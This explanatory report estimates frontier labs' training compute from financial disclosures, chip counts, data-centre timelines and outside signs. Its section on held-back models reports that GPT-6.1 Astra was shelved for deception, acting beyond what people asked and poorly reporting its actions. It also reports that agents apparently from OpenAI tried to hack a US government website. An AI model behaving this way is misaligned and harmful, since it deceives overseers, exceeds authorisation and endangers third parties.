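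Elsewhere in the same article, Sevilla and colleagues assume that only 40% of OpenAI's compute went to inference. They raised their estimate of inference costs in March 2026, and the 40% figure probably predates that change. Their article also shows that revenue is a poor guide to inference spending, because OpenAI spent roughly $4 billion of the $8.8 billion on free users.

**Anthropic.** The 2025 figures come from press reports of the company's own projections, which Epoch AI calls "somewhat speculative". They add up to the $6.8 billion compute bill used earlier, but they all trace back to The Information, so the match is not an independent check. Anthropic's later accounts provide a better check. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company, compute and infrastructure cost $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025. A $6.8 billion total for the year would leave $2.4 billion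 for the fourth quarter, which fits between the average of about $1.5 billion for the first three quarters and about $3.4 billion for the first quarter of 2026.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to research and development. By estimate, less than a third went to serving customers. EconoTimes gives the exact total as $8.945 billion, a third of which is $2.98 billion. If everything else went to research and development, that was at least $5.96 billion.

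That split implies that Anthropic's spending on inference fell from about 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 to at most 18 cents in the first half of 2026. Cheaper inference and higher prices per task could explain much of the change, but the two figures may also be based on different definitions of the cost of serving customers. The compute that Anthropic's engineers use when they work with Claude, for example, could be counted in that cost or left out.

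Downing's split only runs through June, and Anthropic's bill for the third quarter was larger than for the entire first half. At 18 cents of inference per dollar of revenue, the third quarter's $17.0 billion of revenue would have needed about $3.1 billion of inference, again just under a third of the bill. It is therefore reasonable to assume that two-thirds of the third-quarter bill went to research, unless Anthropic bought its expensive short-term compute mainly to meet customer demand.

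Research compute is a smaller share of a lab's total expenses than of its compute spending, and the two percentages are easy to confuse. In 2025, it was 42% of Anthropic's total spending, including salaries, but 60% of its compute spending. Multiplying the compute bill by 42% would therefore underestimate spending on research compute by about 30%.

### How much of the research goes to final runs

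The best evidence on final training runs comes from MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. Both companies also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate the FLOP used to train each one. Denain and Wu combined the spending disclosures with these estimates.

They first matched each year of spending with the models released in the 12-month period that began one quarter later, because a lab pays for training some months before it releases the model. For MiniMax, they matched spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with models released in 2025.

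They then converted each model's FLOP into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The factor of 3,600 converts FLOP per second to FLOP per hour. Denain and Wu ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 50,000 draws, varying the price, the utilisation and, where a developer had not disclosed enough information, the FLOP count. A final run here includes both pre-training and post-training. If a company released both a base model and a further-trained version of it, they counted the base only once.

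For OpenAI, they took the final-run costs from Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024.

| Company | Research compute spending | Models released | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5bn in 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141m, October 2024 to September 2025 | January to December 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216m, July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% |

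Final runs accounted for less than half of research spending in all three cases, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others. That finding would hold even if the data contained large errors, but the individual percentages are much less reliable.

OpenAI's figure depends mostly on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give a cost of about $390 million, roughly four-fifths of the $480 million for all of OpenAI's final runs. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, a month before the period ended. If the release had come in April, the same method would have put OpenAI's share at about 2%.

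MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's total research spending at $141 million for twelve months, but Epoch AI's comparison of company spending gives $142 million for only nine of those months. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax spent more over the full year, and the final runs' share was below 22.6%, perhaps as low as 17%.

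Z.ai's disclosed spending covers computing services from other companies but leaves out any research it ran on its own hardware, so the final runs' true share is probably a little below 12.3%. The result is also sensitive to the choice of dates, because about $183 million of the $216 million was spent in the second half of the period. The same is true of any fast-growing lab. If spending grows fourfold a year, moving the spending period by one quarter changes the final runs' share by a factor of 1.4.

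Denain and Wu considered whether labs behind the frontier should put a larger share into final runs. Such labs can learn from publications, train on the leading models' output, or benefit from knowing that something is possible, so they need fewer experiments. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on, fits this idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. The comparison covers only three companies, with wide errors on each, so it can't answer the question. OpenAI's 9.6% share is the closest match for another leading lab, but it describes a single year in which one large model dominated.

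### What the rest of the research compute buys

Labs use most of the remaining compute to work out what to train. Researchers test ideas on small models, then try the promising ones at several larger sizes to see whether the benefit persists before they risk a long run on them. Labs also use existing models to write training data.

Research outside the final training runs tends to use chips less efficiently, because jobs fail, chips sit idle between experiments, and researchers stop to debug. Denain and Wu warn that their percentages therefore measure spending, not computation. If OpenAI's other research reached half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for 9.6% of the spending but 17.5% of the FLOP.

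A lab that urgently wants a larger model can also exceed the historical percentages. For example, it could pause many of its experiments for three months and give their chips to one large run.

### From dollars or chips to FLOP

Two formulas give the size of a run. One starts from money:

FLOP = dollars ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

The other starts from hardware:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

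The money formula and the hardware formula both give the same chip-hours. The money formula needs the price per chip-hour, and the hardware formula needs the number of chips and the length of the run. The hardware formula is better for an outsider who knows the number of chips, because the price is one of the least certain inputs.

The calculations below use the H100's 16-bit peak speed, 10^15 FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation, one H100e does about 1.1×10^18 FLOP in an hour. Denain and Wu assumed a peak speed about 1.5 times as high for the one model they knew had used 8-bit numbers in training. An analyst who uses the 8-bit peak for a run that used 16-bit numbers will get double the correct answer.

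### An illustration with a $40 billion budget

The following example is illustrative, not an estimate of any lab's plans. Its budget is close to Anthropic's annualised compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, as You calculated it.

| Step | With OpenAI's 9.6% | With MiniMax's 22.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute budget for a year | $40bn | $40bn |
| Two-thirds for research | $26.7bn | $26.7bn |
| Final runs' share | $2.6bn | $6.0bn |
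| H100e-hours at $2 | 1.3 billion | 3.0 billion |
| FLOP at 30% utilisation | 1.4×10^27 | 3.3×10^27 |
| Multiple of GPT-4 | 66 | 155 |

These totals cover all the final runs in a year. At OpenAI in 2024, the largest run took about four-fifths of the total. At that proportion, the largest run would be 1.1 to 2.6×10^27 FLOP. A lab that trained four equally large models would have a quarter of the total for each.

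Such a run would fit on the lab's chips, but it would occupy two-thirds of the research chips for over three months. The hardware formula gives 2.6×10^27 FLOP for one million H100e running for 100 days at 30% utilisation. That takes 2.4 billion chip-hours, which cost $4.8 billion at $2 an hour, or 18% of the research budget. The $40 billion would rent about 2.3 million H100e around the clock, with 1.5 million of them for research. If the lab kept to OpenAI's 9.6% of the research budget, it could afford only about 530,000 chips for the same 100 days.

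Using every research chip for 100 days would give about 3.9×10^27 FLOP. Anyone who claims that a lab with this budget is completing a larger run in that time needs to explain the extra compute. The lab might be training with 8-bit numbers, which could account for part of it, or using chips that had been serving customers.

The chips in one run also have to exchange data constantly, so a lab can't simply add up small groups of chips in different cities. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size a month in late 2025. At that rate, a run of 2.6×10^27 FLOP would take about 160 days. To finish in 100 days, a lab would need a larger site or several connected ones.

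The money formula can also be used in reverse to judge other people's claims. A run of 10^28 FLOP, nearly 500 times GPT-4's training compute, would cost about $18.5 billion at the same price and utilisation. If final runs took 9.6 to 22.6% of research compute, and research took two-thirds of total compute, the lab would need a compute budget of $123 to $289 billion a year. The lower end is slightly more than the $117 billion a year that Anthropic has committed to spend, on average, from late 2027 to 2030. Cheaper chips would reduce the required budget, as would concentrating more of the research compute on one model.

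### How the range widens

The illustration varied only the final runs' share. The next table starts from the middle of the illustration's range, 2.1×10^27 FLOP, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Values tried | All final runs, 10^27 FLOP | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget for the year | $29bn to $40bn | 1.5 to 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Research share | 46% to 74% | 1.5 to 2.4 | 1.6 |
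| Price per H100e-hour | $3 to $1.50 | 1.4 to 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Utilisation | 15% to 35% | 1.1 to 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Final runs' share of research | 9.6% to 22.6% | 1.4 to 3.3 | 2.4 |

The low budget is what Anthropic would spend in calendar 2026 if its fourth quarter matched its third. The research shares are OpenAI's in 2025 and 2024, and the price and utilisation ranges are those Denain and Wu used. In their appendix, they treat the ends of these ranges as the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the true values could lie outside them.

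The year's final runs would come to 2.3×10^26 FLOP (11 times GPT-4's training compute) if every input took its least favourable value, and 5.6×10^27 FLOP (nearly 270 times) if every input took its most favourable. If the errors are independent, the likely range narrows to between 5×10^26 and 2.4×10^27 FLOP, or 26 to 115 times GPT-4's training compute.

The middle of that narrower range is 1.1×10^27, about half the illustration's starting value. The starting value is higher because the illustration's budget and utilisation are both near the top of their ranges. Each choice looks reasonable by itself, but most plausible changes would lower the estimate.

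The price of compute can vary, though it is the input analysts most easily treat as constant. Half of Anthropic's third-quarter bill went on the short-term compute that Rijo described. The average price was about $2.20 per H100e-hour if the bill covered two million H100e, or about $2.80 if it covered only 1.6 million. The higher price would reduce the FLOP in the illustration by more than a quarter.

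Estimating from the number of chips requires neither the budget nor the price of compute. If two million H100e run for a year at 30% utilisation, with two-thirds of them on research and the same shares for final runs, the result is 1.2 to 2.9×10^27 FLOP. This agreement with the illustration is expected, because the two million figure was itself based partly on the compute bill. The remaining uncertainty comes from how the lab divides its chips and how well it uses them.

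### Comparison with named models

The size of the illustrated runs can be compared with estimates for models released in 2024 and early 2025. The GPT-4.5 estimate comes from applying the hardware formula, at 30% utilisation, to Epoch AI's ranges for the chips and the length of the run. The other estimates are Epoch AI's own.

| Model | Release | Training compute, FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
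| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1 to 5×10^25 | 0.5 to 2.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 0.1 to 1×10^25 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Sora Turbo (video) | December 2024 | 0.1 to 10×10^25 | 0.05 to 5 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | 22 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.2 to 3.5×10^26 | 5 to 16 |

Together, the final runs in the illustration would use 3 to 7 times as much compute as Grok 3's training run. At $2 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation, Grok 3's run would have cost about $850 million, so a lab with a $40 billion compute budget could afford several runs of that size in a year. The budget doesn't determine whether the lab would choose to make one of them much larger. OpenAI probably did not do so with GPT-5.

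The hundredfold range for Sora Turbo shows how little outsiders know when a developer publishes neither the size of a model nor its training data. Knowing the size alone does not help much. Sacra gives 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July 2026. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six FLOP per token (a word or part of a word) for each parameter the model uses on that token, and many large models use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time. If Moonshot had trained on 30 trillion tokens, a figure invented for this example, the run would have taken 5×10^26 FLOP with every parameter in use and 2.5×10^25 with 5% of them.

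### Reinforcement learning and shared base models

Both formulas assume that a run has a single utilisation rate and a clear beginning and end. Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, fits neither assumption well.

Most of the work in reinforcement learning is producing the model's attempts at tasks. In pre-training, the chips can process all the words of a text at once, because the text already exists. An attempt has to be written one token at a time, and the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for every token, which leaves their arithmetic units idle for much of that time. Some attempts also take far longer than others, which can leave chips idle until the slowest one finishes.

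Denain and Wu give inconsistent ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, with 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. The appendix describes the simulation in more detail, so its range is more likely to be the one they used for their results.

The difference matters once reinforcement learning takes up much of the budget. Suppose a lab pays $2 per chip-hour and spends $2 billion on a final run, half on pre-training at 30% utilisation and half on reinforcement learning.

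| Utilisation in reinforcement learning | Pre-training FLOP | Reinforcement learning FLOP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, the same as pre-training | 5.4×10^26 | 5.4×10^26 | 10.8×10^26 |
| 10%, the middle of the range in the text | 5.4×10^26 | 1.8×10^26 | 7.2×10^26 |
| 3%, about the middle of the range in the appendix | 5.4×10^26 | 0.5×10^26 | 5.9×10^26 |

An outsider who assumed 30% utilisation throughout would overestimate total FLOP by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. At 3% utilisation, reinforcement learning uses half of the money but contributes only 9% of the FLOP. Each FLOP of reinforcement learning therefore costs several times as much as one of pre-training, so a combined FLOP count doesn't show how the lab divided its money. If a lab moves its budget from pre-training to reinforcement learning, its FLOP count will make it seem to be training smaller models, even if its spending on each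 model is rising.

For OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1 and 30% of the compute used to train the base model. It presumed that the base models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The size of o1's training run depends on whether it includes the base model's training. The extra training alone might have used a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4o's run, in which case the total would be slightly more than GPT-4o's. A comparison between models needs to use the same measure throughout.

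When several models share a pre-trained base, adding up their training totals counts the base's compute once for each model. If a lab pre-trains one base with 5×10^26 FLOP and makes three models from it, each with another 0.5×10^26, it has used 6.5×10^26 FLOP. Adding the three models' separate totals gives 16.5×10^26, about two and a half times the correct figure. This mistake would also inflate the final runs' share of research compute, which is why Denain and Wu counted each base once.

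Names are an unreliable sign of which models share a base. Sacra reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are sold as separate products, are the same underlying model with different safeguards and access rules. If so, the second release adds almost nothing to the count of training runs. Sevilla and colleagues think that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 may have a different base from GPT-5, despite the similar name. Its knowledge ends at a later date than GPT-5's, and OpenAI reportedly built it on a new architecture. A later knowledge cutoff suggests a new base because the model has trained on newer text, but a lab can also add newer text by continuing to train an old base.

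## The delay between funding and release, and the models now unreleased

A lab can train a model only on chips that are already running, so the funding for a new model comes months or years before its release. The delay depends mostly on whether the lab rented chips that someone else had installed or waited for a new data center to be built.

### How long each stage takes

The table's waits for rented and purchased chips are estimates from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The construction range also comes from Epoch AI, as reported in GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). CoreWeave disclosed the installation times. The pre-training row uses the 90 to 165 days that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5. The last row is based on only one model, GPT-5.5.

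| Stage | Duration |
|---|---|
| Renting chips that already run | Close to zero for small orders |
| Buying chips for an existing building | About half a year |
| Building a data centre, up to first operation | Just over a year to about 3.6 years |
| Installing delivered chips | About three months in May 2025, weeks by late 2025 |
| Pre-training | Three to five and a half months |
| Later training, testing and release | About a month |

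A lab that rents running chips and trains from scratch needs about four to six and a half months. One that starts with an empty field needs one and a half to just over four years. The second total leaves out the installation row because the construction range already covers the time until the first chips are working.

"Small" in the first row means under $30 million, but much larger orders can also be quick if another company has spare hardware. Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceX's Colossus 1 in May 2026, and by the third quarter half of its compute bill was for short-term capacity. Its own leased build-out, announced in November 2025, has been slower. Epoch AI reported in August 2026 that the first racks were going in.

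Construction times vary more than anything else in the table. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, while Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to take four to five years. Quartz (2026) reported that five sites of a gigawatt or more should open in 2026, and that SpaceX aims to bring Colossus 2 to that size in 12 months. Bigger projects tend to take longer. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the wait, though it later uses eight months in the same article and allows that the figure could be four. Anyone who applies one fixed delay to a series of growing funding rounds will therefore date the later models too early.

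Delays can also occur without reducing a contract's value. In November 2025, a developer building a data centre for CoreWeave fell behind schedule, and CoreWeave cut the midpoint of its revenue forecast for the year from $5.25 billion to $5.1 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The affected customer accepted later delivery and a later end date, so the contract kept its full value. An outsider tracking only commitments would have missed the delay.

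The one-month figure for GPT-5.5 is unusually short and may be an underestimate. According to a press report of March 24, 2026, a model code-named Spud had recently finished pre-training. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23 (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, OpenAI, 2026), and its president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that Spud and GPT-5.5 were the same model. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *GPT-5.5 released* had doubted that they were the same, because that would mean an unprecedented rush through the later training and testing. But "recently" could mean several weeks earlier, and some of the testing probably overlapped with the training. Some Nvidia employees had used the model for several weeks before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026).

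Many releases skip the long stages. GPT-5.5 came six weeks after GPT-5.4, and *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) describes labs as increasingly developing their models through small, continuous updates. Six weeks is less than half the shortest pre-training time in the table, so the two models must have overlapped in training or shared a base. There is therefore no reason to expect one new model per funding round.

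### Abilene, from cleared land to GPT-5.5

OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, is the clearest example of this sequence. It was the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building computing capacity with partners. The dates and capacities below come mostly from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which combines satellite images with permits and company statements.

| Date | Event | H100e running |
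|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Crews start clearing land for Buildings 1 and 2 | 0 |
| January 2025 | OpenAI announces Stargate | 0 |
| June 2025 | Oracle delivers the first GB200 racks | 0 |
| September 2025 | Building 1 opens | 127,000 |
| December 2025 | Building 2 opens | 255,000 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 255,000 |
| May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 open (estimate) | 509,000 |
| September 2026 | Oracle has delivered Buildings 5 and 6 | 764,000 |
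| November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 open (estimate) | 1,019,000 |

OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) names GPT-5.5 as a model the company trained at Abilene. The model was released 15 months after the Stargate announcement, but builders had begun clearing land eight months before the announcement, so the full delay was almost 23 months. Press releases are therefore a poor starting point for measuring the delay. They can also describe plans that a company later drops. OpenAI later pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* cites as evidence that plans can change even after construction begins.

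When GPT-5.5 came out, two of the site's eight planned buildings were open. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of those two buildings and their chips at $7.8 billion, compared with $31.2 billion for all eight. Basing an estimate of the hardware behind GPT-5.5 on the whole site would therefore overstate it fourfold.

The opening dates also limit how much training can have happened at the site. If every chip at Abilene had worked on GPT-5.5's pre-training from the day its building opened until March 24, at 30% utilisation, the run would have used about 9×10^26 FLOP, or 42 times as much compute as GPT-4. But "trained at" can refer to any stage of training, and SemiAnalysis claimed in April 2026 that OpenAI used Abilene for the model's reinforcement learning and not for pre-training. If so, Abilene's size doesn't limit how much compute the pre-training could have used.

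Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, so it paid for them, mostly in 2025, and OpenAI pays to use them. OpenAI announced its $122 billion round in March 2026, and pre-training of Spud (GPT-5.5) was reportedly over that month. The round can therefore have contributed almost nothing to the model's pre-training, even though it came just before the release.

### Which year's money paid for the models of late 2026

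*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the model was trained from scratch at the speeds in the table, pre-training began between about February and May. OpenAI would then have paid for the final run in 2026 and for most of the experiments behind it in 2025. Its suppliers would have bought many of the chips in 2025 and started some of the buildings in 2024. OpenAI's share of the money probably came from its $40 billion round of 2025, its revenue, and perhaps the first instalments of its 2026 round.

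Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. If the model was trained from scratch, the same estimate puts the start of the run between late April and early July, though a minor version may have needed far less time. Anthropic's revenue more than covered its compute bill in the first half of 2026, so customers' payments, rather than a particular funding round, could have paid for the final run. Investors' money helped less directly, by reassuring the suppliers and lenders who paid for the hardware up front.

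Anthropic received the proceeds of its listing when the sale closed on November 20, 2026, according to its announcement. If it had rented extra chips and begun pre-training that day, the model would be ready around March 20, 2027, based on the shortest times in the table. The first model trained in a data centre begun that day would come between spring 2028 and about the start of 2031. In early December, two weeks after the closing, no finished pre-training run can have used any of this money. Anthropic could have completed a small update to an existing model by then, but it already had ample cash for that.

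A company can, however, act on money it only expects. Anthropic had made $900.9 billion of commitments before it sold any shares to the public, and its suppliers may have agreed to some of them because they expected a listing. The prospect of the listing may therefore already have affected what Anthropic has trained. But that influence would have come through contracts and loans, and the sum raised in November does not measure it.

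### Three models that labs held back

Since spring 2026, outsiders have learned of three models with unusually strong or worrying abilities that a lab kept from general release, at least for a time. None of the disclosures came from financial accounts.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted **Claude Mythos Preview** to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Those organisations used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish whether the model was much better at finding them.

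Anthropic disclosed that Mythos cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic is not known to have published the model's size or training compute. Some commentators inferred from the price that Mythos was much larger than Opus, and expected the price to fall once newer chips were running. That inference is plausible, but the price also includes a profit margin, and a lab short of chips may raise its prices to hold down demand.

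The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months. On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. By then, the training that produced Mythos Preview had ended at least two months earlier.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

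OpenAI is not known to have disclosed the model's size, its training compute or what the 4,000 attempts cost. The missing cost makes it especially hard to infer the model's scale from its results. A single prompt can start anything from a few minutes to several days of work, so a very large model and a smaller one given more compute per problem could have produced the same manuscripts.

**GPT-6.1 Astra.** OpenAI planned to release this model in October 2026 but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. People had expected it to improve on GPT-6 Astra mainly in working without human help. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive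 Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within authorised limits and one on reporting its actions.

OpenAI gave reasons in some detail but no known figure for size, cost or compute. The version number and the gap of about a month suggest that OpenAI made GPT-6.1 by further training GPT-6 Astra's base, which would have cost much less than training a new model. That is a guess, since names are unreliable evidence of a shared base. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). It could be a corrected GPT-6.1 or the product of separate training, which affects how many training runs an outsider should count.

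The public learned of GPT-6.1 because the *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision and OpenAI confirmed it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approved of the outcome but objected that a private company had made the decision alone. A lab that can decide alone can also shelve a model without telling anyone, so the three known cases are a biased sample. The public is much less likely to learn of a disappointing model that a lab quietly dropped than of one that proves theorems.

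### Why a model stays unreleased, and why the accounts look the same

An unreleased model may be unfinished, too expensive to run for millions of users, unsafe, in use by the lab's own staff, or abandoned. More than one of these can be true of the same model.

| Reason | Closest known case | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Still training | The models whose training OpenAI paused in September 2026 | A statement from the lab |
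| Too costly to serve | None confirmed; Mythos Preview's price fits | Wider release at a lower price on newer chips |
| Held back for safety | Mythos Preview, GPT-6.1 Astra | Test results and access rules |
| Used internally | The mathematics model | Work that the model produced |
| Abandoned | Possibly GPT-6.1 Astra | A successor trained separately |

The pause in the first row came three days before OpenAI confirmed that it no longer planned to release GPT-6.1. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company had stopped training its latest models and would resume only with additional safeguards. It was the second such pause in three months, after one in July that followed a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. In one week of September, OpenAI therefore had at least one model it had decided not to sell and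 others it had stopped training.

OpenAI's funding did not change that week. Its compute bill probably changed little, because its long rental contracts continued after the training stopped. It could also have moved the chips to other research or to serving customers.

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on rented compute for a final training run that ends in June. Its accounts through June include that $1 billion in a larger research total, and they would be the same whichever of the five reasons the lab had for keeping the model back. If the lab sells the model in July, revenue and inference spending may rise. If it doesn't, the model adds to neither, whether the lab kept it back because it was dangerous or because it was unimpressive. Heavy internal use might add to research compute in later quarters, but so would starting the next training run.

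A funding round is weak evidence about a lab's unreleased models, because investors may have put in their money before the training run began. Funding can show at most that a lab could have paid for an unreleased model of a certain size. High research spending with few releases is equally consistent with a highly capable unreleased model and with a year of failed experiments.

### Other outside signs

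**Satellite images and permits** give the earliest warning of new capacity, since land clearing is visible more than a year before the first chips run. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. Analysts count the cooling units on a building, estimate how much heat they can remove, and infer the power of the chips inside. The actual cooling capacity could be twice or half the estimate, depending on fan speed. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of that figure.

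Data center opening dates are less certain than they look on a chart. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. At Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished from above on March 24, 2026, but few cars were parked beside them. On April 22, Oracle was still reporting only 200 megawatts in operation, so Epoch AI dates their opening to late May. Overhead images also don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers, though they do help establish the earliest date training could have begun at the site.

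**Job postings.** *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined the openings that the leading labs listed in early March 2026. OpenAI had 21 for designing its own chips and 15 for a consumer device, which seems to be portable and have a camera. Anthropic had no chip-design openings but several for overseeing data centres that partners build. It was also hiring people to create training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks), including very realistic ones for long tasks. OpenAI was hiring for related work on models that learn from simulators and from playing against themselves.

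Job listings indicate what kind of training a lab is preparing, which funding figures don't. They are much weaker evidence of its scale and timing. One listing can lead to ten hires or none, and 20 openings may belong to a large team or to one that doesn't exist yet. Research made up only 12% of Anthropic's openings and 7% of OpenAI's, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. These figures cover vacancies, not staff, so they don't show that research was shrinking. Epoch AI later applied the method to Chinese labs in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, reasoning that a lab has to reveal which skills it needs in order to hire for them.

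A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests, can correct a count of training runs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* (2026), for example, explains that GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses more compute for each answer, so the two products needed only one training run. Because developers usually publish the card on release day, it is good evidence about a released model but usually comes too late to help identify one still in development.

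Condon reports that Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI did not confirm the attempt, though it was reviewing several incidents from the summer involving its agents and government sites. This newer kind of evidence can show what a lab's systems attempt outside the lab, but only the lab has the logs needed to tie the activity to a particular unreleased model.

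Outside evaluators embedded in a lab can see models before release. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

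Reports of this kind could show whether a lab is still training a model or has finished it and is using it, which none of the other signs shows reliably. They are less likely to show how much compute a lab used, because evaluators focus on risk and a lab would want to redact commercial details such as the size of a training run.

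## What the size of a training run says about capability

An outsider who knew the exact size of a training run would still not know what the model could do. The best reason to expect a more capable model from a larger run is a set of regularities called scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and the amount of text it was trained on.

### What scaling laws predict

Developers track a model's error during pre-training with a number called the loss. It is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that a simple formula fitted the results:

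L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is a floor on the loss, because text is partly unpredictable however good the model is. The other two terms shrink as power laws, one as N grows and the other as D grows.

The team's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.937. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so ten times the compute allows about 3.2 times as many of each. The loss then falls to 1.865, a drop of 3.7%. The model's average uncertainty about the next token falls from a choice among 6.9 equally likely tokens to a choice among 6.5. Another tenfold increase would lower the loss by only 0.05. The formula's constants are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the experiments in 2024,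 and with their constants the first tenfold increase also lowers the loss by only 0.05.

These curves are smooth enough that a lab can fit them to small runs and forecast the loss of a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A lab that can afford ten times the compute can therefore count on a lower loss before it spends the money.

A lab can't tell from a lower loss which tasks the model will manage. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of them routine, so a large gain in mathematics and a small gain in punctuation can lower it by the same amount. The relation between loss and capability is even less direct for long tasks. A model that gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time completes the whole task 37% of the time. Raising its accuracy by half a percentage point per step, to 99.5%, raises that to 61%.

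Post-training also changes what a model can do, even when the pre-training is the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after post-training. On knowledge tests, models with only pre-training were already close to the best scores at their level of compute. On mathematics and instruction following, they were far below the best scores, and some did worse than models trained with less compute.

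### How well compute predicts test scores

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that capability depends on training compute. It uses the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models. MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Ten times the compute multiplied a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Among the top-scoring models, compute accounted for roughly 80 to 90% of performance.

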